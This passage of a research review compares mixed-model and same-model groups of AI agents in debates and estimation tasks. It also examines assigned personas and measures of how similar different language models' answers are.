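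The agents' reasons changed more easily than their verdicts. After another agent disagreed with it, Qwen usually lowered its rating of its own earlier statement from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" but kept its chosen option. In one debate, Inkling and GPT-5.6 Terra both completely rejected the claim that university matters more for boys than for girls. Terra objected to two of Inkling's reasons, that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted both objections and dropped the argument from rights, but kept its verdict.

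## Mixed and same-model groups on questions with checkable answers

Nobody could tell whether Inkling had corrected a mistake or given up a good reason when it dropped its argument from rights. On questions with an answer key, researchers can tell whether a group's answers got better or worse as it converged. Two studies from 2026 scored the answers of both same-model and mixed-model groups, and their results conflict. Because neither study scored arguments, they can show whether agents gain from talking to a different model, but not whether those agents hear a wider range of reasons.

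### Disks in a jar and conference papers

*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) applied a procedure designed for people to three small models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Each agent answered a question alone, discussed it in a chat with two others, and then answered again in private. The chat imitated human ones, with messages of about seven words, a random speaking order and at most ten rounds. Agents were told to try to reach consensus, and they learned one another's opening answers only if someone mentioned them.

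In one task, the agents looked at 14 photographs of a jar and estimated how many plastic disks it held (between 38 and 589). In another, they rated 100 papers submitted to NeurIPS, an AI conference, on a scale from 1 to 10. The conference had chosen half of the papers for talks and rejected the other half, so the "correct" answers in this task are human judgments.

The researchers compared each group's agreed number with the average of its three opening answers, so a group that only averaged those answers would show no improvement. On the jar question, the mixed groups' squared error (measured on a logarithmic scale) fell from 0.195 for the average to 0.164 for the agreed number. This is roughly a drop from being off by a factor of 2.8 to being off by a factor of 2.5.

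To test whether this gain depended on mixing, they ran 56 groups of three copies of each model on the jar and compared them with 56 randomly drawn mixed groups. For the papers, they ran 120 groups of each composition on 20 of the submissions. The effect sizes below are the differences between the average and the consensus, in standard deviations.

| Group | Jar: effect size | Jar: p | Papers: effect size | Papers: p |
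|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Claudes | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Three OpenAI models | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| Three Geminis | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| One of each | 0.48 | 0.0003 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

Copies of the same model gained nothing measurable from discussion, as Choi and colleagues' theory predicts for identical agents that weigh one another's answers equally. Mixing models is one way to break that symmetry. Another is to assign different roles, as Yoa and colleagues do by making one agent the leader and the others its supporters.

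The evidence against any benefit for copies is moderate. For the jar, the data are about four to six times as likely if there is no effect as if there is one, depending on the model. But for the OpenAI copies, the plausible range still includes an effect of 0.41, about as large as the 0.40 found across all the mixed groups. The p-values also treat groups that saw the same photograph or paper as independent, which makes the 0.02 for mixed groups on papers look like stronger evidence than it is. Still, all 600 mixed groups that rated papers showed nearly the same effect (0.25), so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

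Different models can still make similar mistakes. Averaging the three models' estimates for the jar reduced the squared error only from 0.230 to 0.195. It would have fallen to a third if the models' errors had been independent, with no shared tendency to guess too high or too low.

Mixed groups still almost always agreed, but mixing changed how good the agreed answer was. Of the 168 mixed groups that discussed the jar, 167 reached consensus, as did all 600 that discussed papers.

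### When one model is better than the group

The mixed groups gained from discussion, but three copies of Gemini were still more accurate on the jar task. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues call this "expert dominance", where one model is so much better at the task than its partners that adding them makes the result worse.

The researchers looked for the same pattern in two further tasks, using only mixed groups. In one, agents read records of another AI agent's work and rated how suspicious it was. In the other, they forecast results of the 2026 football World Cup. In both tasks, the mixed groups' answers after discussion were better than the average of each model's separate answers.

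| Task | Most accurate model | More accurate than the mixed groups? |
|---|---|---|
| Disks in a jar | Gemini | Yes (p = 0.0006) |
| Conference papers | Claude | Yes (p = 0.0004) |
| Detecting sabotage | Claude | Not significantly (p = 0.31) |
| World Cup | Gemini | Yes (p = 0.01) |

Gemini was the best model in two tasks and the weakest in the other two. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues therefore recommend discussion among different models, since nobody could have known beforehand which one to trust. The advice is reasonable for anyone who would otherwise pick a model at random, because the mixed groups outperformed most of the single models. But the researchers didn't test whether a few practice questions would have identified the best model, which might well have worked for counting disks.

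Differences in ability, rather than in how members see the problem, may also explain why mixed groups gain from discussion. Suppose a jar holds 200 disks, and Gemini guesses 160 while the other two models guess 80 and 90. The average is 110. If discussion moves the group towards Gemini's guess and it settles on 130, it beats the average, but three copies of Gemini guessing around 160 would have done better still. Discussion can't help the three copies in this way, because none is consistently more accurate than the others.

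The published results don't show whose opening answer each group ended up closest to, which would test this. Groups might also have improved by ignoring outliers. If three agents guess 100, 110 and 400, the average is about 203 but the median is 110. Comparing each group's consensus with its median opening answer would show whether discussion did more than reduce the effect of outliers.

GPT usually prevailed in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debates, but in a moral discussion nobody can check whether the agent that prevails is the expert.

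### Ten small models revising their answers

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) found little benefit from discussion in mixed or same-model groups. They ran teams of ten agents on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Ministral 3. The questions were arithmetic problems with unusually large numbers, and multiple-choice exam questions in subjects such as college physics and formal logic.

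Every agent answered once and then revised its answer twice. In the debate condition, it saw the other nine agents' answers, with their reasons and stated confidence, before each revision. In the self-correction condition, it saw only its own previous answer. The team's answer was the one with the most votes. Because the number of revisions was the same, comparing the conditions isolates the effect of reading other agents' responses. The table shows the percentage of questions each team got right.

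| Team | Arithmetic, debate | Arithmetic, self-correction | Exam, debate | Exam, self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Qwens | 58.8 | 61.0 | 60.7 | 66.7 |
| Ten Llamas | 39.3 | 41.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 |
| Ten Ministrals | 20.7 | 48.3 | 62.0 | 65.3 |
| Qwen and Llama | 33.7 | 35.0 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| Llama and Ministral | 62.0 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 54.5 |

All the same-model teams did worse in debate than in self-correction, though the differences for Llama were too small to rule out chance. The Qwen agents did better on arithmetic when they read reasoning about unrelated problems (63.2%) than when they read one another's reasoning about the problem they were solving.

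Ministral's arithmetic results are the clearest evidence that agents can abandon correct answers as they converge. In 100 cases, the team found the right answer through self-correction but not through debate. In 56 of those cases, most of the agents had been right before the debate began.

Each mixed team had five agents on each of two models. Self-correction again scored higher than debate in three of the four comparisons. The exception was the Llama and Ministral team on arithmetic, which scored 62.0% in debate, 12 points above its self-correction score and well above the debate scores of teams of ten Llama or ten Ministral agents.

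For this same pair on the exam questions, the share of questions that at least one of the ten agents answered correctly fell from 73.5% before the debate to 65.5% after it, but rose to 85.0% under self-correction. The team's accuracy after debate was 48.0%. The share with at least one correct answer partly measures how scattered the answers are, since ten agents guessing at random among four options would include the correct one 94% of the time. So the fall shows that debate reduced the variety of answers, but not all of the lost variety reflected knowledge.

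The results for mixed teams are preliminary. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested only two pairs, on 100 questions per task. They describe this as a single run, but a score of 54.5% on 100 questions requires at least two runs.

One comparison also looks wrong. Bertalanič and Fortuna emphasise that a mixed team of Qwens and Llamas scored 25 points lower on arithmetic than ten Qwens. But before any agent had read another's answer, at least one agent in the mixed team had the correct answer on only 19.3% of the questions, compared with 45.3% for ten Llamas. The mixed team's five Llamas should have reached at least half of that, about 23%, on their own. The mixed team may have received harder questions, or something may have gone wrong in the run. Either way, the deficit existed before the discussion started, so discussion can't have caused it.

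### What might reconcile the two studies

Stronger models might be better at recognising a good argument. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) used much stronger models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) in groups of three. The agents forecast 202 events, read one another's forecasts and reasons, then revised their own forecasts once. Schneider and Schramm scored the forecasts by log loss, a penalty that grows as a forecaster gives less probability to what happened. Always answering 50% scores 0.69.

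| Group | Information | Before | After | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of each model | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| One of each model | Split among agents | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies | Split among agents | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Mixed groups improved by about 4% and copies did not improve. Schneider and Schramm tested each row separately, but a rough calculation from their figures suggests that mixed groups and copies differ significantly when information is shared (p ≈ 0.01). They used each group's median forecast both before and after discussion, so the gain can't come merely from ignoring one outlier.

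A stronger model doesn't necessarily benefit from discussion, though. Bertalanič and Fortuna also tested a larger Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Its copies scored 58.6% on arithmetic after debate and 63.0% after self-correction, and 96.5% of the agents ended with their team's most common answer. Copies of a small Qwen model trained to reason at length didn't gain from debate on arithmetic. They did on the exam questions (90% against 87%), but with 100 questions that difference may be due to chance.

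Team composition may matter more than the number of agents. In a group with one agent per model, no agent reads answers from another copy of its own model. In a team of five Llamas and five Ministrals, each agent reads four answers from its own model and five from the other, so a mistake typical of Llama may seem to be confirmed by four other agents. Reducing the number of answers each agent read from nine to two hardly changed Qwen's accuracy, but Bertalanič and Fortuna tested this only in groups of copies, where every answer comes from the same model anyway.

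The type of answer may matter too. Jar estimates, paper ratings and forecasts are all numbers, so a group can move partway towards its best member's answer. On a multiple-choice question, an agent has to keep its answer or abandon it. Mixed teams can sometimes improve even then, as Llama and Ministral did on arithmetic. Some moral experiments use ratings and others use a choice between verdicts, so mixing models may not have the same effect in all of them.

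To follow its best member, a group also needs some sign of who that is. Stated confidence was almost useless for this in Bertalanič and Fortuna's teams, because between 79 and 96% of the opening answers, depending on the model, came with a confidence of 100 out of 100. The chat groups had to negotiate an answer instead of voting, which may have brought out better clues, though seven-word messages leave little room for them.

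A better debate procedure might help mixed teams. *ARMOR-MAD* (2026) describes a system of different models in which the pattern of agreement among agents determines whether they debate and when they stop. It outperformed debates with a fixed number of rounds on four sets of reasoning and knowledge questions. The paper credits the mix of models and the adaptive procedure jointly, so the gain doesn't show what each contributes.

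### Does mixing matter only when no answer is correct?

The AI Council's mixed panels agreed less than its panels of copies, by about one vote in seven. In *Preserving Disagreement*, the paper on that experiment, Sela (2026) proposes that mixing models reduces convergence only on questions without a correct answer. Sela argues that training gives each model a leaning towards certain values. Copies share these leanings, so they agree on policy questions, where no fact can prove them wrong. Mixing models with different leanings breaks up this agreement. On a factual question, the evidence leads all the models to the same answer, so mixing them makes no difference.

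The AI Council provides some support for the claim about different leanings. Three evaluators ran on different models but had the same instructions to focus on security. In the child welfare scenario, the one on Gemma2 consistently voted for established methods, while the one on Qwen2.5-Coder often based its arguments on performance instead. But Sela had tested the models beforehand and given each perspective to the model whose vocabulary suited it best, so the mixed panels may have disagreed more than they would have if the same models had been assigned at random.

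The claim about factual questions has weaker support. Sela didn't test factual questions and relied on Zhou and Chen's paper on a debate system called A-HMAD, which Sela attributes to other authors. According to the paper's abstract, the system gives agents different roles, such as logical reasoning or fact-checking, and is 4 to 6 percentage points more accurate than standard debate. The abstract doesn't mention convergence.

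Bertalanič and Fortuna's data provide a better test. They measured the percentage of agents whose final answer matched the most common answer among their peers in the previous round. They call this "sycophancy", but it measures agreement, since it includes agents that held the answer all along.

| Team | Arithmetic | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Ten Qwens | 73.4 | 85.5 |
| Ten Llamas | 58.4 | 70.2 |
| Ten Ministrals | 26.5 | 80.5 |
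| Qwen and Llama | 65.2 | 81.5 |
| Llama and Ministral | 64.6 | 85.0 |

Mixed teams agreed about as much as the average of their two same-model counterparts, or more. This result and the near-universal consensus in Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues' mixed groups support Sela's prediction that mixing models doesn't reduce convergence on factual questions.

The exam results do not support Sela's explanation that evidence draws different models to the same answer. If it did, the answers they agreed on should mostly be correct. In the Llama and Ministral teams, 85% of agents matched their peers' most common answer, but the teams were right only 48% of the time. They must often have agreed on a wrong answer, so something other than the truth was leading them to agree.

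Procedure may instead explain the difference between the studies. Sela's evaluators never read one another's rankings, whereas agents in the factual studies read one another's answers or had to reach consensus. Discussion can also produce agreement among different models on questions with no correct answer, as it did in Todorov and colleagues' Moral Machine debates. So mixing models may increase disagreement in private answers to both kinds of question, and discussion may then remove much of it.

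It also matters whether the agents can find the correct answer. A World Cup match will have a winner, but before kick-off the evidence allows different forecasts. For the agents, predicting the winner may be more like debating housing policy than doing arithmetic.

An experiment could decide between these explanations by giving the same models factual and policy questions in the same format, for example three options and seven agents without assigned values. It would also need the usual controls, which are same-model groups for every model, private answers before and after discussion, and agents that revise alone. Researchers should match the factual and policy questions by how often copies of one model agree, so that the factual ones aren't easier. They shouldn't select questions by how often different models agree, because that would predetermine the result.

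Suppose the largest bloc among copies averages 5.6 of seven votes on both policy and factual questions. If Sela is right, mixing models should reduce that average to perhaps 4.5 on policy questions and leave it near 5.6 on factual ones, even before discussion. If the procedure explains the difference, mixing should reduce both averages at first, and discussion should bring both back up. Factual questions that the models usually get wrong would test the role of evidence directly. If different models agree because of the evidence, mixed groups should agree less than copies on those questions.

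## Assigned viewpoints as a substitute for different models

A developer can give the members of a group different leanings by telling one copy of a model to argue as a libertarian and another as a communitarian, which is simpler than mixing models from several companies. The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) lists three things a persona can specify: a background (what the agent knows), a personality (how it argues) and a stance (the position it must defend). Only opposed stances require agents to disagree. Agents with different backgrounds, such as a biologist and a doctor, may well defend the same policy for the same reasons.

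Personas can create a lot of variety before a discussion starts. Flechtner sorted the members of human assemblies into five clusters per topic by their survey answers, wrote a value profile for each cluster, and gave the profiles to agents. In 60 discussions with two models, the average starting distance between members rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the level in human assemblies. Mixing models without personas added only about three points. However, the profiles described the same considerations the survey covered, so part of the increase shows only that the agents followed their instructions.

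The personas gave the groups different reasons to begin with. Discussion then brought these agents closer together on considerations (p = 0.039) but not on policy preferences. Human assemblies instead converge on preferences while their considerations stay fairly stable.

### The Vendi score

The Vendi score estimates the effective number of distinct texts from how similar they are, so it doesn't need the list of themes or the coder that counting themes requires. A program turns each text into a list of numbers (an embedding) and calculates the similarity of every pair, where 1 means the same content and 0 means unrelated content. Suppose three agents each write a text about the self-driving car crash. In texts 1 and 2, the agents argue that leaving the victim with the bill would be unfair, and in text 3, the agent argues that strict liability would delay a technology that saves lives.

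| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Text 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Text 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The next step is to divide the table by the number of texts and find its eigenvalues, which show how much of the content lies along each independent direction. Here they are (1 + 0.8)/3 = 0.600, (1 − 0.8)/3 = 0.067 and 1/3 = 0.333. They add up to 1, so they can replace the theme shares in the formula for the effective number of themes:

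Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ) = exp(0.306 + 0.181 + 0.366) = 2.35

The three texts count as 2.35 distinct texts. The score would be 1.89 if texts 1 and 2 were identical and 3 if all three were unrelated.

With real texts, the score is harder to interpret, because texts on one subject resemble one another even when their ideas differ. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) report one set of research proposals with an average similarity of 0.815 and a score of 3.09 for 50 proposals per topic. If every pair of 50 texts had a similarity of exactly 0.815, the score would be about 3.25, so a score near 3 doesn't mean that the groups just repeated three ideas. The score is more useful for comparing sets of proposals. When five doctoral students judged which of two sets was more varied, their majority agreed with the score 87% of the time.

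### Research teams with assigned roles

Chen and colleagues had small teams of agents discuss a topic in machine learning for four rounds and then write one research proposal. They planned 50 discussions on each of 20 topics for every type of team. In the main experiment, all the agents ran on DeepSeek-V3 and only their roles differed.

| Team | Roles | Vendi score, all topics pooled |
|---|---|---|
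| Horizontal | First-year doctoral students | 8.08 |
| Leader-led | A senior expert who directs two collaborators | 6.93 |
| Vertical | Senior, mid-career and junior researchers | 6.08 |
| Naive | No distinct roles | 5.57 |
| Interdisciplinary | An AI researcher, a biologist and a medical researcher | 4.65 |

The interdisciplinary team was the least varied, although its members had the most obviously different backgrounds. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the combination of expertise and hierarchy, which they say leads agents to agree on safe generalities. The table does not support this well, because the leader-led team has the clearest hierarchy and the second-highest score.

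A simpler explanation is that every interdisciplinary team had the same three specialists, whatever its topic. Their proposal titles often contained "multi-scale", "clinical" or "biological". Each team wrote only one proposal, so the score compares teams with one another and doesn't measure the range of views within a discussion. Assigning the same three viewpoints to every team can make each discussion more varied while making the teams' discussions more alike.

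Smaller changes to the personas had little effect. Chen and colleagues varied whether the agents in leaderless teams were senior or junior and whether their instructions were directive or exploratory. All four combinations scored between 2.87 and 3.09 within a topic.

The researchers then gave each agent in a team a different model: DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. These scores are averages within topics, so they are lower than the pooled ones.

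| Team | One model, 20 topics | Three models, 5 topics |
|---|---|---|
| Interdisciplinary | 2.197 | 2.943 |
| Leader-led | 2.285 | 2.619 |
| Horizontal | 2.755 | 2.641 |

The interdisciplinary team went from the lowest mean to the highest. With only five topics, the differences among the three mixed teams could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

The comparison with the single-model team may overstate the benefit of mixing models for one reason and understate it for another. Elsewhere, the paper gives a score of 3.092 for an interdisciplinary team of DeepSeek copies under what appear to be the same conditions. Against that baseline, mixing models would have reduced variety slightly. But the mixed teams wrote only 25 proposals per topic, and the Vendi score tends to rise with the number of texts. If the proposals were evenly spread, the mixed teams' score of 2.943 for 25 proposals would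 correspond to roughly 3.4 for 50, higher than either baseline.

A larger experiment gives clearer evidence that mixing helped. Across all 20 topics, with 50 discussions each, horizontal teams mixing the same three models scored 3.402, compared with 2.755 for teams of DeepSeek-V3 copies. The mixed teams were more varied on 19 topics. This contradicts the paper's conclusion, drawn from the five-topic test, that mixing adds nothing to horizontal teams. However, the experiment included no teams of GPT-4o or Claude copies, so copies of one of those models might have been just as varied as the mixed teams.

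All these teams were generating research ideas rather than justifying norms, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that team structure has the same effects on other tasks. A research team can benefit from an idea that nobody would defend yet, but a reason for making the manufacturer pay must be relevant to who ought to pay.

### Two agents from the same party

Experimenters can also use personas to test whether like-minded agents form an echo chamber, by giving several agents the same viewpoint. Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) did this in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, using Republican and Democrat agents running on Llama 3.2. Each agent had a persona of about 100 words, including a personal history, core beliefs and trusted news sources. A third agent, described as neutral, had no party.

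The agents debated four questions: whether to ban partial-birth abortion, whether to adopt stricter gun laws, whether immigrants take jobs from American-born workers, and whether a city should accept a polluting factory. Each debate had opening statements, ten rounds and closing statements, and Bandaru and colleagues ran each setup ten times. Another model, Mistral 7B, scored every statement from 1 (strong disagreement with a position) to 7 (strong agreement). The researchers counted a group as an echo chamber if its average scores moved away from the midpoint of 4 over the rounds.

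Pairs of agents from the same party did not form echo chambers. When a neutral agent joined them, attitudes became more intense in three of the eight combinations of party and topic: Republicans on immigration, and Democrats on guns and abortion. On guns, the neutral agent moved with the Democrats.

Bandaru and colleagues show these changes only in graphs and report no slopes, so their size is hard to judge. A comparison of male and female personas gives some sense of scale. In groups of two Democrats and a neutral agent debating immigration, the Democrats' median scores were about 0.7 points higher when all the personas were male (3.47 and 3.01) than when all were female (2.78 and 2.35).

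In the Republican pairs, one agent typically abandoned its persona and argued against the other, even though both had the same model and the same party. If likeness alone produced echo chambers, such pairs should have shown the effect most strongly. The format may have encouraged the disagreement, because agents had to rebut each other's points, and two agents who agree have nothing to rebut. In the standard debates, partisan agents also had instructions to win over a neutral agent, which may have given both Republicans a reason to keep arguing their party's case.

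In the standard debates, the neutral agent agreed with the Democrat on guns from the start, so adding it to two Democrats may just have created a group of three who agreed. This can't explain the Republican result, because the neutral agent leaned towards the Democrats on immigration. Adding an agent also made the group larger, which may have affected the results. Some of the upward or downward trends could also be chance, since there were eight combinations with ten runs each.

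In these debates, the neutral agent was no more likely to side with a partisan that ran on the same model.

### Agents that drop their assigned views

The contrarian Republicans illustrate a problem that researchers noticed early. In *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) gave copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo different nationalities and had groups of five discuss survey questions about international relations. Each agent answered privately before and after the discussion. They excluded agents whose first answers did not match their country's survey results, so those who took part had adopted their assigned views at least once. The table shows how many gave a different answer after a debate.

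| Opening answers in the group | Agents with a minority answer | Agents with the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| All five the same | – | 29% |
| Four against one | 53% | 46% |
| Three against two | 59% | 54% |
| Three, one and one | 76% | 54% |
| All different | 81% | – |

Only some of these changes were conformity. GPT-3.5's answers seem to have been unstable as well as easily influenced by other agents. A lone dissenter was only slightly more likely to change its answer than the four agents it disagreed with, and about half of the dissenters that changed did not adopt the group's decision. Across all the debates, almost 16% of final answers matched neither the agent's first answer nor anything the agents had argued.

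Agents also did not always keep their assigned nationalities. In 3.1% of debate messages, an agent claimed a nationality other than its own, often one mentioned in the previous message. Telling agents to defend their opinions made this more common, as the rate was only 0.3% when they were told to collaborate. Some agents changed their view before any other agent had spoken, after reading only which nationalities would take part.

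Qian found that newer models keep their own answers much better on questions from the same collection, but did not give the agents nationalities or other viewpoints to defend. A model that rarely changes its own answers might be worse at maintaining an assigned opinion.

More direct evidence comes from the constitutional assemblies that Ricaud and Galushko ran in April 2026, where the authoritarian persona was supposed to oppose the others. In this role, Z-AI's model voted against 94% of provisions, while Mistral's model and Elephant Alpha, a model from an undisclosed developer, voted for all of them. Social pressure can't explain these votes in favor, because the two models' authoritarian agents had made cooperative proposals before reading anyone else's. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) uses the term "persona collapse" for this kind of failure, where a model behaves much the same whichever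 persona it is given.

Other personas fade gradually. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews evidence that models follow their instructions less closely as a conversation gets longer, including a 2026 study that found this across several model architectures. One proposed cause is that the persona takes up only a few lines at the start, while the text competing with it grows every turn. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* relates this drift to the idea that a model without a human partner settles into the character its training reinforced most.

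Current models still lose assigned views, though how often depends on the model and the role. Nobody seems to have repeated the nationality experiment on the leading models of late 2026, which may do considerably better.

### Does the model's leaning remain?

Some of this evidence suggests that a persona mostly changes how a model words its arguments. In the constitutional assemblies, each model kept its own thematic emphasis even though they all played the same characters, and the same character behaved differently from model to model. The Libertarian voted against 37% of provisions when Gemini played it, 3% when Mistral did and none when Elephant Alpha did. In the AI Council, the evaluator told to be pragmatic voted much as the same model did under other instructions.

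The details of a persona may matter less than having one at all. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) drew groups of ten from a set of 20 personas and found no strong effect of any particular persona or combination on the group's results. Having personas still mattered, perhaps because they helped the agents distinguish themselves from one another.

Better-chosen personas can make responses more diverse, at least in creative tasks. In *Breaking Homogeneity*, Moon (2026) chose personas as a set, since a persona adds little if another one already produces similar answers. A search procedure repeatedly generated new personas and kept the more distinctive ones. In a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, these personas raised the diversity of responses by 78.8% over giving the model only the task. In a second set of open-ended tasks, they separated the responses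 nearly twice as much as random personas did. The experiment doesn't show whether that variety would survive a discussion. In moral dilemmas, pairing a deontologist with a utilitarian affected the outcome of discussion, although both agents may only have been returning to the model's usual judgment.

The most direct comparison of the two methods also concerns creative work. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) compared texts and other artifacts from a Qwen model without personas, the same model with personas, and five models with personas. In some ways of working together, adding personas increased diversity, and mixing models increased it further. However, the Qwen agents with personas had worked in groups that included the other models, so some of the gain credited to personas may come from that contact. The paper also had no set from five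 models without personas, so it can't show whether mixing models alone does as well as personas alone.

Personas can change more than the wording of arguments, since Flechtner's agents rated considerations and policies very differently once they had value profiles. But assigning opposed viewpoints may not make different models unnecessary. A model told to argue as a libertarian gives its own version of libertarianism, and copies of it presumably share whatever that version leaves out.

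Even when a model maintains its assigned persona, the persona may not influence the result. Adding an authoritarian persona to a constitutional assembly did not measurably change the themes of the final text, even with models that played the role as intended. The authoritarian had one of six votes, which was not enough to block a provision.

When agents give their opinions privately and only once, opposed personas probably add more variety than a change of models, and they take almost no effort to set up. Personas hold up less well in a long discussion because they depend on an instruction at the top of a growing transcript. Different models can also shift toward one another's positions, as Gemini did toward GPT's, but their leanings come from training.

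## How much different models differ in the reasons they give

Mixing models can add only as much variety as exists between them. Training gives each model its own leanings, but Patel and colleagues list several reasons to expect little variety between models. Developers draw on overlapping collections of web text, use similar architectures, train every model to predict the next token, and then adjust the results with similar methods. Researchers have disagreed about how similar the models' answers are, partly because the usual measure of similarity is easy to misread.

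### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known measurement in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 26,000 real chatbot requests that have many acceptable answers, such as requests for ideas or short pieces of writing. They tested more than 70 models on 100 of these requests, and their main analysis covers 25 of the models. Each model answered each request 50 times. They then turned the answers into embeddings and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair, the kind of similarity score used to calculate the Vendi score.

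In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair, while answers to unrelated prompts scored 0.1 to 0.2. Jiang and colleagues also found that the 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers to each prompt came from about eight models on average.

One possible cause is the automated scorers that developers use in training. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers, and found that the scorers' ratings matched people's less closely when several answers were about equally good. A scorer that rates one of several good answers above the others could train a model to give that answer more often, though Jiang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

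### Why two answers to one question look alike

Suppose a program describes a text by four features: its subject, its recommendation, its style and its reason. If all four count equally, the similarity of two texts is the number of features they share divided by four. Consider three texts:

- A: "The manufacturer should pay, because it would be unfair to leave the victim with the bill."
- B: "The manufacturer should pay, because the cost will push it to build safer cars."
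- C: "The bread should cool first, because hot bread is hard to slice."

A and C score 0.25 because they share only their style, while A and B score 0.75 because they share everything except the reason. A and B would still score 0.75 if two people had written them. The reason is the only difference that matters here, but next to 0.25, a score of 0.75 looks like near-total agreement.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured this effect in answers shared by Jiang and colleagues. They sorted the answers to each prompt by idea, once with a clustering program and once with a language model. They then compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as the metaphors of time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.72 with the first sorting method and 0.70 with the second, compared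 with 0.11 for answers to different prompts. Much of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues reported therefore comes from answering the same prompt.

Some similarity remains. Among Jiang's pairs of answers to the same prompt, 61% scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. That is two to three times the 20 to 32% among the pairs with different ideas. But any group that sometimes repeats an idea, including a group of people, will score above a baseline made up only of different ideas. The remaining difference therefore shows that the models repeat ideas, but it doesn't show that they do so more than people would.

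The similarity scores are also a rough guide to whether two answers share an idea. A pair of answers with the same idea scores higher than a pair with different ideas about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The typical score for answers with different ideas ranged from 0.26 to 0.90 depending on the prompt, so no single threshold works for every prompt.

The 50 most similar answers came from eight of the 25 models, a figure that is similarly hard to interpret on its own. All 50 would come from one model if every model wrote in a completely distinct way, and about 22 models would appear if the models were indistinguishable. Eight is closer to the first case.

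### One common metaphor and many rare ones

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time". Jiang and colleagues reported that the answers formed just two clusters, one about a river and one about a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues asked each of 15 mostly newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for a metaphor about time 50 times, and had a language model record what each answer compared time to. They classified 2,150 answers from 43 of the models in Jiang's study the same way.

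Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and 90.2% of the older ones. Weaving appeared in only 13.6% and 3.3%, and wasn't the second most common comparison in either set. Both sets had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. Jiang and colleagues call the weaver a secondary cluster in a revised version from October 2026.

The correction doesn't make the answers look much more varied. The effective number of metaphors in the new set was 6.2, but five of the models often listed several metaphors in one reply. Among answers that gave only one, 85% used the river and the effective number was 1.9. However, time drew some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so the example makes models look more alike than they usually are.

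The rare metaphors show that the models can produce alternatives, which a different prompt might bring out. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to work out what most models would write and then do something else. All five increased the variety of the embeddings, but it is less clear that they produced more ideas. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance (p = 0.39).

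The twelve topics also allow a rough estimate of what mixing models adds. Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.81, while the variety that Schaeffer and colleagues report for the whole pool implies about 0.65 for two answers from different models. Some of this difference must come from format, since a list of metaphors doesn't look much like a single sentence. The difference is still substantial, and it comes from a paper mostly about whether models are too similar.

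### Different models compared with different people

Neither paper compared the models with people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* by using an existing collection of conversations written by volunteers. They chose 30 prompts in each of 13 languages, all with at least three human answers, and had 23 open-weight models answer each prompt 50 times.

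| Authors of the two answers | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model twice | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

Two different models gave less similar answers than two copies of one model on all 390 prompts. On average, similarity was 0.107 lower. Between different people, it was 0.200 lower than between copies of one model, so by this measure changing models produces a little over half the drop in similarity seen with different people.

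Format may again explain some of the difference between models. Five of the Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and Davey and colleagues included this text when they calculated similarity. That would make these models look less like the others even if their answers were the same.

The comparison with people has other weaknesses. The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones (2,337 characters against 585). Cutting all the answers to 500 characters hardly changed the gap for copies of one model, but Davey and colleagues did not repeat this check for pairs of different models. They also had only about three human answers to each prompt, so the human figure for any one prompt is unreliable, though the average over 390 prompts is not.

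Different models' answers were more alike than people's in 12 of the 13 languages. In Basque, people's answers were more alike. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 gave answers that were more alike than people's. The other eight pairs all included one of two very small models that often wrote incoherent text in languages other than English. A weak model can therefore make a mixed group look more varied just by making mistakes.

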